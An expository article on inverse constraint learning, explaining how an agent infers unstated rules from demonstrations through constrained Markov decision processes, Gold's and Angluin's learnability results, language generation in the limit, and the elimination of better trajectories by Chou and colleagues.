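# How an agent can learn unknown constraints from observed behaviour

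## What does it mean to learn a constraint from behaviour?

Learning a constraint from behaviour means inferring an unstated rule by watching someone who already follows it. New employees and visitors to a foreign country learn rules this way. In robotics and machine learning, researchers call this inverse constraint learning. The learner is a computer program that receives recordings of correct behaviour by a demonstrator, which can be a person or another agent, usually along with a description of what the behaviour was meant to achieve. It then estimates what the demonstrator was not allowed to do.

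For example, a robot might watch a person walk from a garden gate to a front door. The person wants to get there in as few steps as possible, and there are three routes.

| Route | Steps | Reward | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 4 | −4 | never used |
| Along the path | 6 | −6 | used every time |
| Round by the road | 7 | −7 | never used |

The lawn has no fence or sign. The robot will soon run its own errands in this garden, so it needs to know where it may go.

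### Rewards, costs and thresholds

Most work on the subject describes a scene like this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves through trial and feedback). A state is the situation at one moment, here the spot where the person stands. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as a step to the left. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each action also earns a numerical reward, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. In the garden, every step earns −1.

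A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each available action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is an observed trajectory that the learner treats as correct. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. If the model includes nothing else, the best policy in the garden crosses the lawn.

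A constrained Markov decision process adds a second set of numbers. Every pair of state and action now carries a cost c as well as a reward r, and a threshold ε limits the cost. The agent's problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The usual reference for this model is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

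*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) gives the example of a delivery truck that can serve company A, B or C for a reward of 5, 3 or 1, and then loses 1 for the trip to its final warehouse. Without a weight limit, the truck serves A and ends with 4. The truck weighs 300 kg when loaded for A, 200 kg for B and 100 kg for C, so a 200 kg limit rules out A. The best remaining choice is B, for a total of 2. The limit doesn't change any of the rewards, and A would still be ruled out if its reward were larger.

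### Hard and soft constraints

The threshold determines how strict the constraint is. Costs in this setting are never negative, so requiring an expected cost of zero rules out every costly trajectory. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a hard constraint. The agent may never enter a state, or take an action in it, if doing so carries a cost. Those states and actions make up the forbidden set. A threshold above zero gives a soft constraint, which allows some costly trajectories as long as the average cost stays within the threshold.

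Suppose that stepping onto the lawn has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting. Under a threshold of 0, the person's best policy is to take the path, with a reward of −6. Under a threshold of 0.2, the person may cross the lawn one day in five, which raises the expected reward to −5.6.

A soft constraint limits only expected cost, so individual trajectories can still exceed the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this warning about the expected-cost limit it uses to define safety. In one of Gaurav's illustrations, the costs of three trajectories average exactly the budget of 3, but only one trajectory stays within it. Designers can instead limit the probability of exceeding the budget. The strictest form of this limit, set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires total cost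 to stay within the budget with probability one. This is also a hard constraint, even when the budget is greater than zero, because no permitted trajectory may exceed the budget.

The distinction matters a good deal to a learner. If the rule about the lawn is a hard one, a single correct walk across the grass proves that those squares are allowed. If it is soft, the same walk may only be the one day in five. (Outside this literature the words can mean something else. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), which deals with rules for AI systems in organisations, a hard constraint is mandatory and a soft one is guidance that leaves room for discretion.)

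### Constraints, goals and imitation

Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks specify both what to do and what not to do. The first part is often easy to write as a reward, and it changes from task to task. The second part is a constraint, which applies whatever the reward is. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car that must keep clear of the scene of an accident, wherever its passenger is going. Such a rule could be written into the reward as a large penalty, but the penalty can become too small to enforce the rule when the other rewards change.

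Learning a constraint also differs from copying behaviour. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a program to take the action that the demonstrator took in each state, without accounting for why. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that small errors carry the program away from the demonstrated trajectory, where it makes more errors, and that the copied policy transfers poorly to an environment that works differently.

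If a gardener digs up the garden path, a robot that learned by copying can no longer follow the route it copied, and a robot that knows only the reward will cut across the lawn. The robot then needs to know the rule itself, including whether it covers the road as well as the lawn.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a policy that estimates how safe a state is from its resemblance to the demonstrated ones, without trying to recover the constraint. They want to avoid both an agent that refuses to do anything it has not seen demonstrated and one that pursues high reward in states whose safety is unknown.

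### Why rules go unwritten

Where rules can be written down, doing so is simpler and presumably better than learning them from behaviour. Often they can't be, in some cases because they change with circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap between cars when one merges onto a motorway. A short gap is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but dangerous at speed in the rain. A written rule would need an entry for every combination of traffic, speed and weather.

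Other rules are tacit. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that experts often cannot put their constraints into words, because the constraints are part of their expertise. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* likewise describes many of an organisation's rules as undocumented, existing in its habits and in professional judgement.

There are also too many constraints to spell out. Anwar and colleagues argue that "minimise travel time" works as an instruction to a human driver because people already know the unspoken rules about traffic law and the safety of passers-by. A reinforcement learning agent gets the instruction without those rules. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) makes the same point about everyday requests to AI agents, which leave out things like privacy boundaries and accessibility needs because the speaker expects the listener to fill them in.

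### From inverse optimal control to constraint learning

Reasoning backwards from behaviour is older than the interest in constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 posed the inverse problem of optimal control: given a system and the law that steers it, find what the law optimises. Ng and Russell brought the question into Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their learner sees behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. They also found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem the field still faces. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to tasks such as driving, where people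 can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to weigh their aims against each other.

All of this work explained behaviour entirely through the reward. Scobee and Sastry object that rewards are poorly suited to representing hard constraints. "Never hit a pedestrian" is more naturally expressed as a prohibition than as a penalty in the reward. Roboticists had been learning constraints for some time, but mostly geometric ones of a type chosen beforehand, or constraints specific to a single task.

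In 2018 Chou, Berenson and Ozay posed the problem of learning one constraint that many tasks share. They assumed the reward was known and looked for the constraint, whereas the older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, takes the constraints as given and looks for the reward. Their method searches for trajectories that would have earned the demonstrator more reward, and treats each as evidence that something along it is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank candidate constraints by how probable each makes the demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) required the demonstrator only to do better than any nearby alternative, and allowed for some uncertainty about the reward.

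These methods needed a model of how the environment works, and Scobee and Sastry's also needed a finite list of states. In a 2021 conference paper, Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements. They replaced the list of forbidden states and actions with a neural network that scores any state and action as allowed or not. During training, the learner repeatedly finds a good policy under its current guess at the constraint, compares the resulting trajectories with the demonstrations, and corrects the guess.

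Two lines of work have continued from there, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each. Methods from control theory need only a few demonstrations, but they typically require the system's equations of motion and a constraint of known form. Methods from reinforcement learning can work without either, but they usually need a lot of extra trial and error, during which the learner may violate the constraint it is trying to learn.

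### The standard problem and its assumptions

In the usual form of the problem, the learner has the states, the actions, the reward and a set of demonstrations, but not the constraint. It must find a constraint under which an agent that maximises the reward would behave as the demonstrator did.

Scobee and Sastry call the model without the constraint the nominal model. A nominal model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road might have a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine might manage only 4 m/s². Both the legal limit and the physical one count as constraints here, because both exclude from the recordings some behaviour that the nominal model allows.

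The main reason to assume that the learner knows the reward is that the problem is much harder otherwise. Gaurav explains that many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same behaviour, and that fixing the reward removes much of the ambiguity. He also fixes the threshold, since doubling it along with every cost has no observable effect. Even then, several constraints will usually fit the demonstrations.

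The standard problem also assumes quite a lot about the demonstrator and the data:

- The demonstrator never breaks the rule. In Scobee and Sastry's method a single violation among the demonstrations is enough to stop the learner from finding that constraint, and it may settle on a looser one.
- The demonstrator is good at the task. Versions of this assumption differ in strength. Chou and colleagues let the demonstrator fall short of the best permitted trajectory by a stated fraction. Scobee and Sastry use a maximum-entropy demonstrator, for whom permitted trajectories become exponentially more likely as their reward rises. Some such limit is necessary: a person content to walk half as far again as necessary might take the 6-step path with the 4-step lawn wide open.
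- The learner knows what else the demonstrator could have done. For Chou and colleagues this means the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal of each task. Anwar and colleagues make do with a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations themselves.
- The constraint stays the same across demonstrations, and it depends on things that the learner's description of the world includes. In the method of Anwar and colleagues it can depend only on the current state and action. "Keep off the lawn" qualifies. "Wipe your feet before you go in" does not, unless the state records whether the person has wiped them.
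- The demonstrations are whole trajectories, and they all come from demonstrators under the same rule.

Researchers have since loosened most of these one at a time. For example, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis, infers constraints from fragments of trajectories and from demonstrators who perform below their best.

All of the assumptions hold in the garden. The robot knows the three routes and their lengths, knows that the person wants to save steps, and can assume that the person breaks no rules. It has seen the person use the path every day, so the path is allowed. Nobody has set foot on the lawn or the road. The path takes two more steps a day than the lawn would, but one fewer than the road. What, if anything, can the robot conclude about whether the lawn and the road are allowed?

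## Can correct examples alone identify a rule?

Suppose first that the robot in the garden does not know why the person takes the path. The lawn and the road could each be allowed or forbidden, so there are four possible rules, and another thousand walks along the path would not rule any of them out. The set of rules that fit the examples is called the version space, and here it stops shrinking after the first day.

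Theorists have studied whether correct examples alone can identify a rule since the 1960s, mostly as a question about learning languages. They treat a rule as the set of sequences it permits, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the trajectories that keep off a lawn. They call the set a "language" and each sequence a "string". A positive example is a string in the language, so a learner that receives only positive examples never sees a string labelled as forbidden.

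### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold formalised the question of whether a learner can identify a rule from correct examples alone. According to *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), he started from the observation that people cannot fully describe the rules of a language they speak, so a learner has to work from examples. Gold's learner knows a class of possible rules that includes the true one. It receives an endless series of positive examples, in any order and possibly with repeats, in which every permitted sequence eventually appears. After each example it guesses a rule. It identifies the rule in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, its guess is correct and never changes. To learn the class, it must do this for every rule in the class and every order of examples. Nobody tells the learner whether a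 guess is right, and it need not know when it has finished.

Gold proved that no learner can identify every rule in a class from correct examples alone if the class contains every finite set of examples and at least one infinite set. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that a weaker condition is enough: the class contains an infinite chain of rules, each permitting everything the previous one does and more, plus one rule that permits everything in the chain and nothing else.

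Imagine a rule about how many parcels a porter may carry at once. R₁ permits one parcel, R₂ permits one or two, R₃ up to three, and so on. R∞ sets no limit. Suppose that some learner could identify every rule in this class. The following series of observations defeats it:

1. Show the porter carrying one parcel, over and over, until the learner guesses R₁. It has to do so eventually, because R₁ may be the truth.
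2. Now alternate between one parcel and two until the learner guesses R₂, which it must also do eventually.
3. Go on in the same way with R₃, R₄ and every later rule.

This series eventually includes every possible load, so it is a fair presentation of R∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on R∞. A learner could avoid this by not changing its guess at some stage, for example by never guessing R₅. But if it is then shown loads of one to five parcels forever, it fails to identify R₅. Every learner therefore fails on at least one rule in the class.

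Correct examples can show that a guessed rule is too strict, but not that it is too permissive. Suppose a learner watches a porter who always obeys a limit on how many items he may carry. If the learner guesses "at most three" and the porter then carries four, the guess is wrong. If the true limit is three and the learner guesses "no limit", every load it sees will fit the guess.

Gold also considered learners that receive negative examples from an "informant", which labels sequences as permitted or forbidden. According to his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner with an informant can identify the context-sensitive languages, a broad class. A learner with only positive examples cannot identify even the regular languages, which are simple enough for a machine with a small fixed memory to check.

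Johnson wrote his paper because psychologists, linguists and philosophers kept misreading the theorem. The theorem depends on how the rules in a class overlap, not on how complicated any one rule is. A single rule is trivially learnable, because a learner can always guess it, and so is an infinite class in which no two rules share a behaviour. The theorem also covers every possible learner, including one that prefers simple rules and one that narrows its guess after seeing a thousand loads without a fourth parcel. Several writers had proposed that children learn from absences of that kind. Johnson replies that such a learner still turns examples into guesses, and the theorem applies to any learner that does.

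His own objection is to Gold's definition of success, which requires the learner to cope with every order of examples, however perverse, and sets no deadline. Children encounter fairly normal conversation and learn their language within a few years, so the impossible cases may never arise for them. The same doubt applies to demonstrators, since a porter isn't trying to defeat the observer. Gold's own paper includes an exception. If a sufficiently simple program picks the order of the examples, and the learner may name a rule by giving a program that lists its members, then the learner can identify every language that a computer can list. Johnson sees no interesting psychological reading of that result, but it does show that the impossibility depends on how little the learner may assume about where its examples come from.

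### When identification succeeds

Without R∞ in the porter's class, the problem becomes easy. The learner guesses that the limit is the largest load it has seen. This guess may be too low at first, but the largest permitted load eventually appears, and the guess is right from then on. Johnson describes the same strategy of always choosing the smallest rule consistent with the examples for the class of all finite sets.

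Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) states it as a requirement that every rule L in the class have a tell-tale, which is a finite set T of L's members such that no rule in the class that contains T is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without risking that the true rule is strictly narrower. The tell-tale of R₃ is a single load of three parcels, because every rule in the class that permits three also permits one and two. R∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of loads has a largest member m, and Rₘ permits all of them but is narrower than R∞.

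Tell-tales are enough because the learner can list the rules and always guess the first one that fits all the examples and whose tell-tale has already appeared. The tell-tale of the true rule K appears after finitely many examples. If an earlier rule forbids something K permits, the examples eventually include that behaviour and rule it out. If an earlier rule permits everything in K and more, its tell-tale can't lie inside K, because no narrower rule in the class can contain it. That tell-tale therefore never appears in full, and the learner never guesses the wider rule. Only finitely many rules come before K, so the learner eventually settles on K. Angluin also proved the converse, that no learner can identify a class in which some rule lacks a tell-tale.

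Choosing the smallest consistent rule is a good cautious habit, but it has two drawbacks. An infinite class may have no smallest consistent rule, and if the class is very rich, the smallest rule permits only what the learner has already seen. In the garden, that rule would never permit leaving the path. The learner can draw conclusions beyond its examples only because the class is restricted.

Much of the later theory concerns useful restrictions on the possible rules. Lange and colleagues describe Angluin's pattern languages, in which a pattern mixes fixed symbols with variables and permits every sequence that results from filling in the variables. Angluin showed that a learner can identify these languages from positive examples. Daniel Reidenbach later proved that the result fails for alphabets of several sizes if variables may also be left empty. Shinohara, in *Inductive Inference from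 Positive Data Is Powerful*, instead limited the number of clauses in a logic program. A certain restricted kind of logic program can describe any context-sensitive language, and for any fixed n, the languages that need at most n clauses are learnable from positive examples. Constraint learners in robotics rely on the same kind of restriction when they assume, for example, that the forbidden set is a single box.

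### Approximate learning

It may be enough for a learner to get close to the rule. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) replaces exact identification with closeness under some measure of distance between languages, and recovers Gold's theorem as a special case. The classes in Gold's theorem become learnable under a simple measure based on counting, but the paper dismisses such measures as irrelevant to how people acquire language.

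Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. After a number of examples set in advance, the learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with an error of at most ε. With only positive examples, the rule "everything is allowed" would meet this requirement, because it never makes a mistake on a permitted behaviour. The learner must therefore also avoid permitting what is forbidden, and the natural way to do so is again to choose the smallest consistent rule.

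Suppose a learner watches cars on a road where every driver obeys an unknown speed limit, and guesses that the limit is the highest speed it has seen. The guess can never be too high. It is meaningfully too low if more than 5% of the traffic goes faster, which can happen only if every observed car came from the slower 95%. With 59 cars, the probability of this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, whatever the distribution of speeds.

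Speed limits can be learned this way because they have two features. Where two limits both apply, their combined effect is another speed limit, so there is always a strictest limit that fits the examples. The class of speed limits also has a small VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of behaviours that its rules can split into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. Rectangular permitted areas on a floor plan also have both features, but rules of the form "one room in this hotel is off limits" do not. If a cleaner has entered 100 of the 1,000 rooms, 900 such rules still fit. A learner that picks one of them will probably permit the forbidden room, while one that obeys all 900 can enter only the 100 rooms it has seen the cleaner enter.

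Even in the favourable case, the 5% refers only to the traffic that the learner observed. If every driver on a road with a limit of 100 km/h keeps below 60 because of the bends, the learner will settle on a limit near 60 and still count as accurate.

### The size principle

A Bayesian learner gives each rule a probability and updates it according to how likely the examples would be if that rule were true. The absence of a behaviour from the examples can therefore be informative. Suppose one rule permits 10 behaviours, another permits those 10 and 90 more, and the demonstrator picks at random from whatever is permitted. Each example among the 10 has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the wide one. Three such examples have probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so they favour the narrow rule 1,000 to 1. A learner that initially thought the wide rule 50 times as likely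 would then favour the narrow one 20 to 1.

Among the rules that fit the examples, the evidence favours smaller ones by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. It gives the learner a reason to choose the smallest consistent rule and a measure of how confident to be.

All of that depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose somebody picked three of the 100 behaviours without regard to the rule, then checked them and found all three permitted. Each behaviour was equally likely to be picked under either rule, and both rules permit all three. The ratio is therefore 1, so the learner has no reason to prefer the narrow rule.

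Even a small doubt about whether the person chooses at random among permitted routes greatly weakens the evidence. In the garden, if the choice were random, ten walks along the path would favour the rule "path only" over the rule "all three routes" by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. But if the learner sees a 10% chance that the person would take the path every day out of habit, even with all three routes open, the ten walks have a probability of slightly over 0.1 under "all three routes". The odds then fall to just under 10 to 1, and no number of further walks along the path will raise them above 10 to 1.

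### Permitted behaviour without the rule

A learner may not need to identify a rule to follow it. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's set-up but change the task. After each example, the learner must output a sequence not yet among the examples. It generates in the limit if, after some finite time, the rule permits every output. The paper proves that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of rules that each permit infinitely many sequences, including lists for which identification is impossible.

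One of their examples is the class of all arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, some of which run forever in one direction and some in both. No learner can identify the rule, because a progression that runs in both directions has no tell-tale. But a learner that has seen 10 and 13 can infer that 16, 19, 22 and so on are permitted, whichever progression is the true one. It can keep producing permitted numbers without finding out where the progression starts.

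In general, the rules that still fit may have nothing in common beyond the examples, so the algorithm has to risk an error. At step t, it takes the first t rules in the list and discards those inconsistent with the examples. It calls a surviving rule critical if it is a subset of every surviving rule before it in the list. It then outputs the first unseen member of the last critical rule.

Suppose the first rule in a list permits all positive whole numbers, rule 2 the multiples of 2, rule 3 the multiples of 3, and so on, and rule 2 is the true one. The first example is 4. The learner considers only rule 1 and outputs 1, which is forbidden. After the next two examples, 12 and 8, the learner also considers rule 2 and outputs 2. After a fourth example, 20, rule 4 is the last critical rule, so the learner moves to the multiples of 4 and outputs 16. That is permitted, though the learner is now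 more careful than it needs to be. The next example, 6, refutes rule 4, so the learner returns to the even numbers.

The proof works the same way. For each rule listed before the true rule K that fails to cover all of K, the learner sees a refuting example in finite time. After the last of these refutations, K is critical from then on. Each critical rule is contained in the one before it, so once the learner has looked far enough down the list to include K, it picks either K or a rule inside K, and everything it outputs is permitted.

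The theorem assumes no probabilities, and the learner gets no feedback. The learner must be able to check whether a given sequence belongs to a given rule on the list, and every permitted sequence must eventually appear among the examples. The restriction to countable lists is mild, because any collection of rules with finite written descriptions is countable. For uncountable collections, the guarantee can fail. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct one in which every algorithm, for some choice of rule and examples, never produces a permitted sequence. Other collections are learnable only if the learner may keep making errors for ever at some limited rate.

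A guarantee that holds only "after some finite time" is weak for an agent that has to respect a constraint, because the learner may first break the rule any finite number of times and can't tell when the errors have stopped. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that when the list of candidate rules is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for the learner to produce only permitted sequences. No fixed number is enough to identify the rule, even with two candidates. If one rule permits all strings and the other only strings of even length, the learner can't determine which is true from any fixed number of even-length strings.

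### How much breadth is lost

A learner can satisfy the definition of generation in a useless way. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that outputs only powers of 10 when the rule permits all positive whole numbers. It never makes a mistake, but it uses almost none of what the rule permits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can also end up using less and less of what is permitted, because it keeps moving to narrower rules to avoid mistakes. They left open whether every algorithm must do this.

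Learning to produce everything a rule permits is generally as hard as identifying the rule. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gives a list of rules for which no learner can achieve this full coverage. Kalavasis and colleagues then proved that a learner can eventually produce all the unseen permitted sequences, and no others, exactly when the list meets Angluin's tell-tale condition, which also determines whether the rule can be identified from correct examples.

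Allowing the learner to miss finitely many sequences helps a little. For example, a list might contain one rule that permits every number and, for each n, a rule that forbids only n. The learner can't always identify the rule, because no finite set of examples shows that nothing is forbidden. But a learner that is wrong about one number misses only that number, so it can still meet the weaker requirement. If the learner must also settle on a fixed set of outputs, the full tell-tale condition applies again.

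Later work requires the learner to produce a share of the permitted sequences. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the sequences in a fixed order, such as order of importance, and measure the fraction of the first n permitted ones that the learner produces. The lower density is the highest level that this fraction eventually stays above, or arbitrarily close to, as n grows. The original algorithm can have a lower density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found one that always achieves at least 1/8. Later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, they raised the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible for a deterministic learner. Cai and colleagues have since given a much simpler algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, and a better guarantee for learners that make random choices.

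| Which examples appear, and in what order | Learner | Best guaranteed lower density |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted sequences, from an opponent who reacts to the learner | Deterministic | 1/2 |
| All permitted sequences, in an order fixed beforehand | Randomised | 1 − 1/e, about 0.63 |
| Only some permitted sequences, with lower density α | Deterministic | α/2 |

All three results assume a countable list of infinite rules and one output per example. The figure of 1/2 is better than it sounds, because even a learner that knows the rule can be held to it by an opponent who keeps presenting the most important unused sequence and so takes every other one. The half that such a learner misses consists of sequences it has already seen demonstrated.

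The last row of the table is closest to real demonstrations, since nobody demonstrates everything they are allowed to do. In one of Kleinberg and Wei's examples, each possible rule forbids a single number. The true rule forbids an odd number, but the learner sees only even numbers, so it can never find out which odd number is forbidden. It can still succeed by combining rules, adding more and more unseen numbers to the set it avoids until that set includes the forbidden one, though it then avoids many permitted numbers as well.

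Average coverage can also hide large gaps. A robot might use half of everything it is allowed to do and still never enter one wing of a building. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures coverage region by region and shows that, for some countable lists of candidate rules, every learner that eventually stops breaking the true rule must leave arbitrarily large regions almost unused. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) examines how much local coverage a learner can guarantee. When the sequences lie along a line, the best guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list and the true rule, and one learner achieves the best value for every rule at once. When they lie in a space of two or more dimensions, there may be no such learner. Achieving the best coverage under one candidate rule can mean accepting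 worse coverage under another, so the designer has to decide which rules matter most.

Random examples don't remove the conflict between validity and full coverage. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis and colleagues assume the examples come from an unknown distribution that gives every permitted sequence some chance of appearing. For most lists of candidate rules, a large family of models, including those that predict text one token at a time, still cannot achieve both. If the learner also sees negative examples, full coverage without errors is possible for any countable list. A learner that sees only correct behaviour has no negative examples, but if it knows the demonstrator's goal, it can sometimes infer them from the options the demonstrator passed up.

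## How does a known goal reveal what is forbidden?

The robot in the garden knows that the person wants to save steps and breaks no rules. The lawn route is shorter than the path, so the person would have taken it if it were allowed, and something along it must be forbidden. The road is longer than the path, so the person would avoid it whether or not it was allowed, and the robot learns nothing about it. Two of the four possible rules about the lawn and the road are left, one that forbids only the lawn and one that forbids both.

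If a demonstrator earns as much reward as the constraints allow, then any trajectory that would have earned more, and that obeys every limit the learner knows about, must break a constraint the learner doesn't know about. Knowing the demonstrator's goal therefore provides the negative examples that Gold's learner lacked. They are weaker than ordinary negative examples, because they show that a trajectory breaks a rule without showing where. If the lawn route crosses three squares, for example, there are eight ways to allow or forbid them, and the inference rules out only the one that allows all three.

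### Elimination by better trajectories

Chou and colleagues turned this inference into an algorithm. The hardest part is finding the better trajectories, because each must obey all the known constraints and be one the demonstrator could have carried out.

The algorithm treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space and explores that space by hit-and-run sampling. Starting from the demonstration, it picks a random direction and works out how far it can go before the trajectory becomes impossible or stops being better than the demonstration. It jumps to a random point on that stretch, then repeats from there. In the long run, this samples evenly from all the possible trajectories that are better than the demonstration.

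The learner then divides the space of states into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. A solver for integer programs, which are problems with whole-number unknowns, looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each better trajectory

Each solution is a forbidden set that fits the evidence, and there are usually many. To test whether a cell must be forbidden, the learner assumes the cell is allowed and runs the solver again. If there is no longer a solution, every forbidden set that fits the evidence includes that cell, so the cell must be forbidden. The learner repeats this test for each cell that no demonstration has visited.

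The better route crosses three lawn squares, a, b and c, so O(a) + O(b) + O(c) ≥ 1, meaning that at least one of them is forbidden. The learner can't yet conclude that a is forbidden, because if a is allowed, b or c could still be forbidden. The same is true of b and c. If the person then walks over a and b to reach a bench, both squares must be allowed. Assuming that c is also allowed would require 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible, so c must be forbidden. The rule therefore doesn't cover the whole lawn, and may only protect a newly seeded patch.

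Small departures from a demonstration are the most informative. If a better trajectory crosses n undecided cells, at least one of them must be forbidden, which rules out only one of the 2ⁿ ways to label them. When n is 1, that cell must be the forbidden one. The algorithm therefore keeps most of a demonstration fixed and resamples short stretches of it. This is valid when, for example, the total reward is a sum over steps, because improving one stretch then improves the whole trajectory.

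### Counting the rules that remain

Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a 5-by-5 grid. The demonstrator can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and takes the shortest route that avoids a U-shaped forbidden set. Any of the 25 cells could be forbidden, so the version space begins with 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also fit the better trajectories |
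|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Without the goal, a demonstration only shows that the cells it passes through are allowed. The first demonstration visits seven cells, which leaves 18 undecided and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, eight cells are still unvisited, so 2⁸ = 256 sets remain possible. An agent that knows the goal can also rule out any set that would have allowed the demonstrator a shorter route, which leaves three.

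Forbidding an additional unvisited cell never contradicts the evidence, because no demonstration enters that cell and every better trajectory still contains a forbidden one. So one of the three sets must consist of all eight unvisited cells. The other two must each leave out a single cell. If a set left out two, the sets that restore one or both of them would also fit the evidence, making at least four in total. The learner can therefore conclude that six cells are forbidden, and that at least one of the other two is.

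To tell which of the three sets is correct, the agent would need a shorter route that enters one of those two cells and is otherwise safe. Chou and colleagues found that no start and goal provide such a route. Both cells are forbidden, so no demonstrator will walk through one and show that it is allowed. Further demonstrations therefore can't help, and any choice among the three sets has to rest on some other assumption, such as a preference for forbidden sets with smooth outlines.

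### How much of a forbidden set can be proved

The grid is an example of a general limit. Chou and colleagues prove that if an agent moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the learner can prove a state is forbidden only if that state lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden set.

To single out a state as suspect, the learner needs a better trajectory on which it knows every other state is safe. The state just before the suspect one on that trajectory is therefore safe, which proves that the suspect state is at most one step from a safe state.

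Suppose the forbidden set is a round pond 10 metres across, and a robot moves at most half a metre per step. At most, the learner can prove that the outer half-metre of the pond is forbidden, which is 19% of its area. With steps of at most 10 centimetres, this limit falls to 4%. If time is continuous, the learner can prove at most that the shoreline is forbidden.

This matters less than it may seem for a robot that starts on dry land, because it can't reach the middle of the pond without first landing in the outer layer. A bigger problem is that the learner can rarely prove that even the whole outer layer is forbidden. If the demonstrator is minimising path length, a demonstration that runs straight along the edge of a forbidden area has no shorter alternative for the learner to learn from. Restrictive dynamics can also rule out alternatives, as when only one sequence of controls leads from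 the start to the goal in the time available.

A learner that knows the shape of the forbidden set can identify more of it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, tested this on a larger U-shaped obstacle. Even with eleven demonstrations, the grid method could prove only part of the obstacle forbidden. When they told the learner that the obstacle consisted of three rectangles, it recovered the obstacle exactly from six demonstrations. If two opposite corners of a rectangle are forbidden, so is everything between them, however far from the edge.

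If the agent knows the shape of the forbidden set, it can also prove that some unvisited states are safe. The grid method can't do this, because it treats each cell as independent. Suppose the forbidden set is a single interval on a line, the points 2 and 8 are safe, and some point between them is forbidden. Everything below 2 and above 8 must then be safe. Such conclusions may be wrong if the assumption about the shape is wrong.

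Describing states by the feature the rule restricts also helps. In one experiment by Chou and colleagues, a robot on hilly ground had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner recovered this limit exactly from a single demonstration by dividing up the range of slopes instead of the map.

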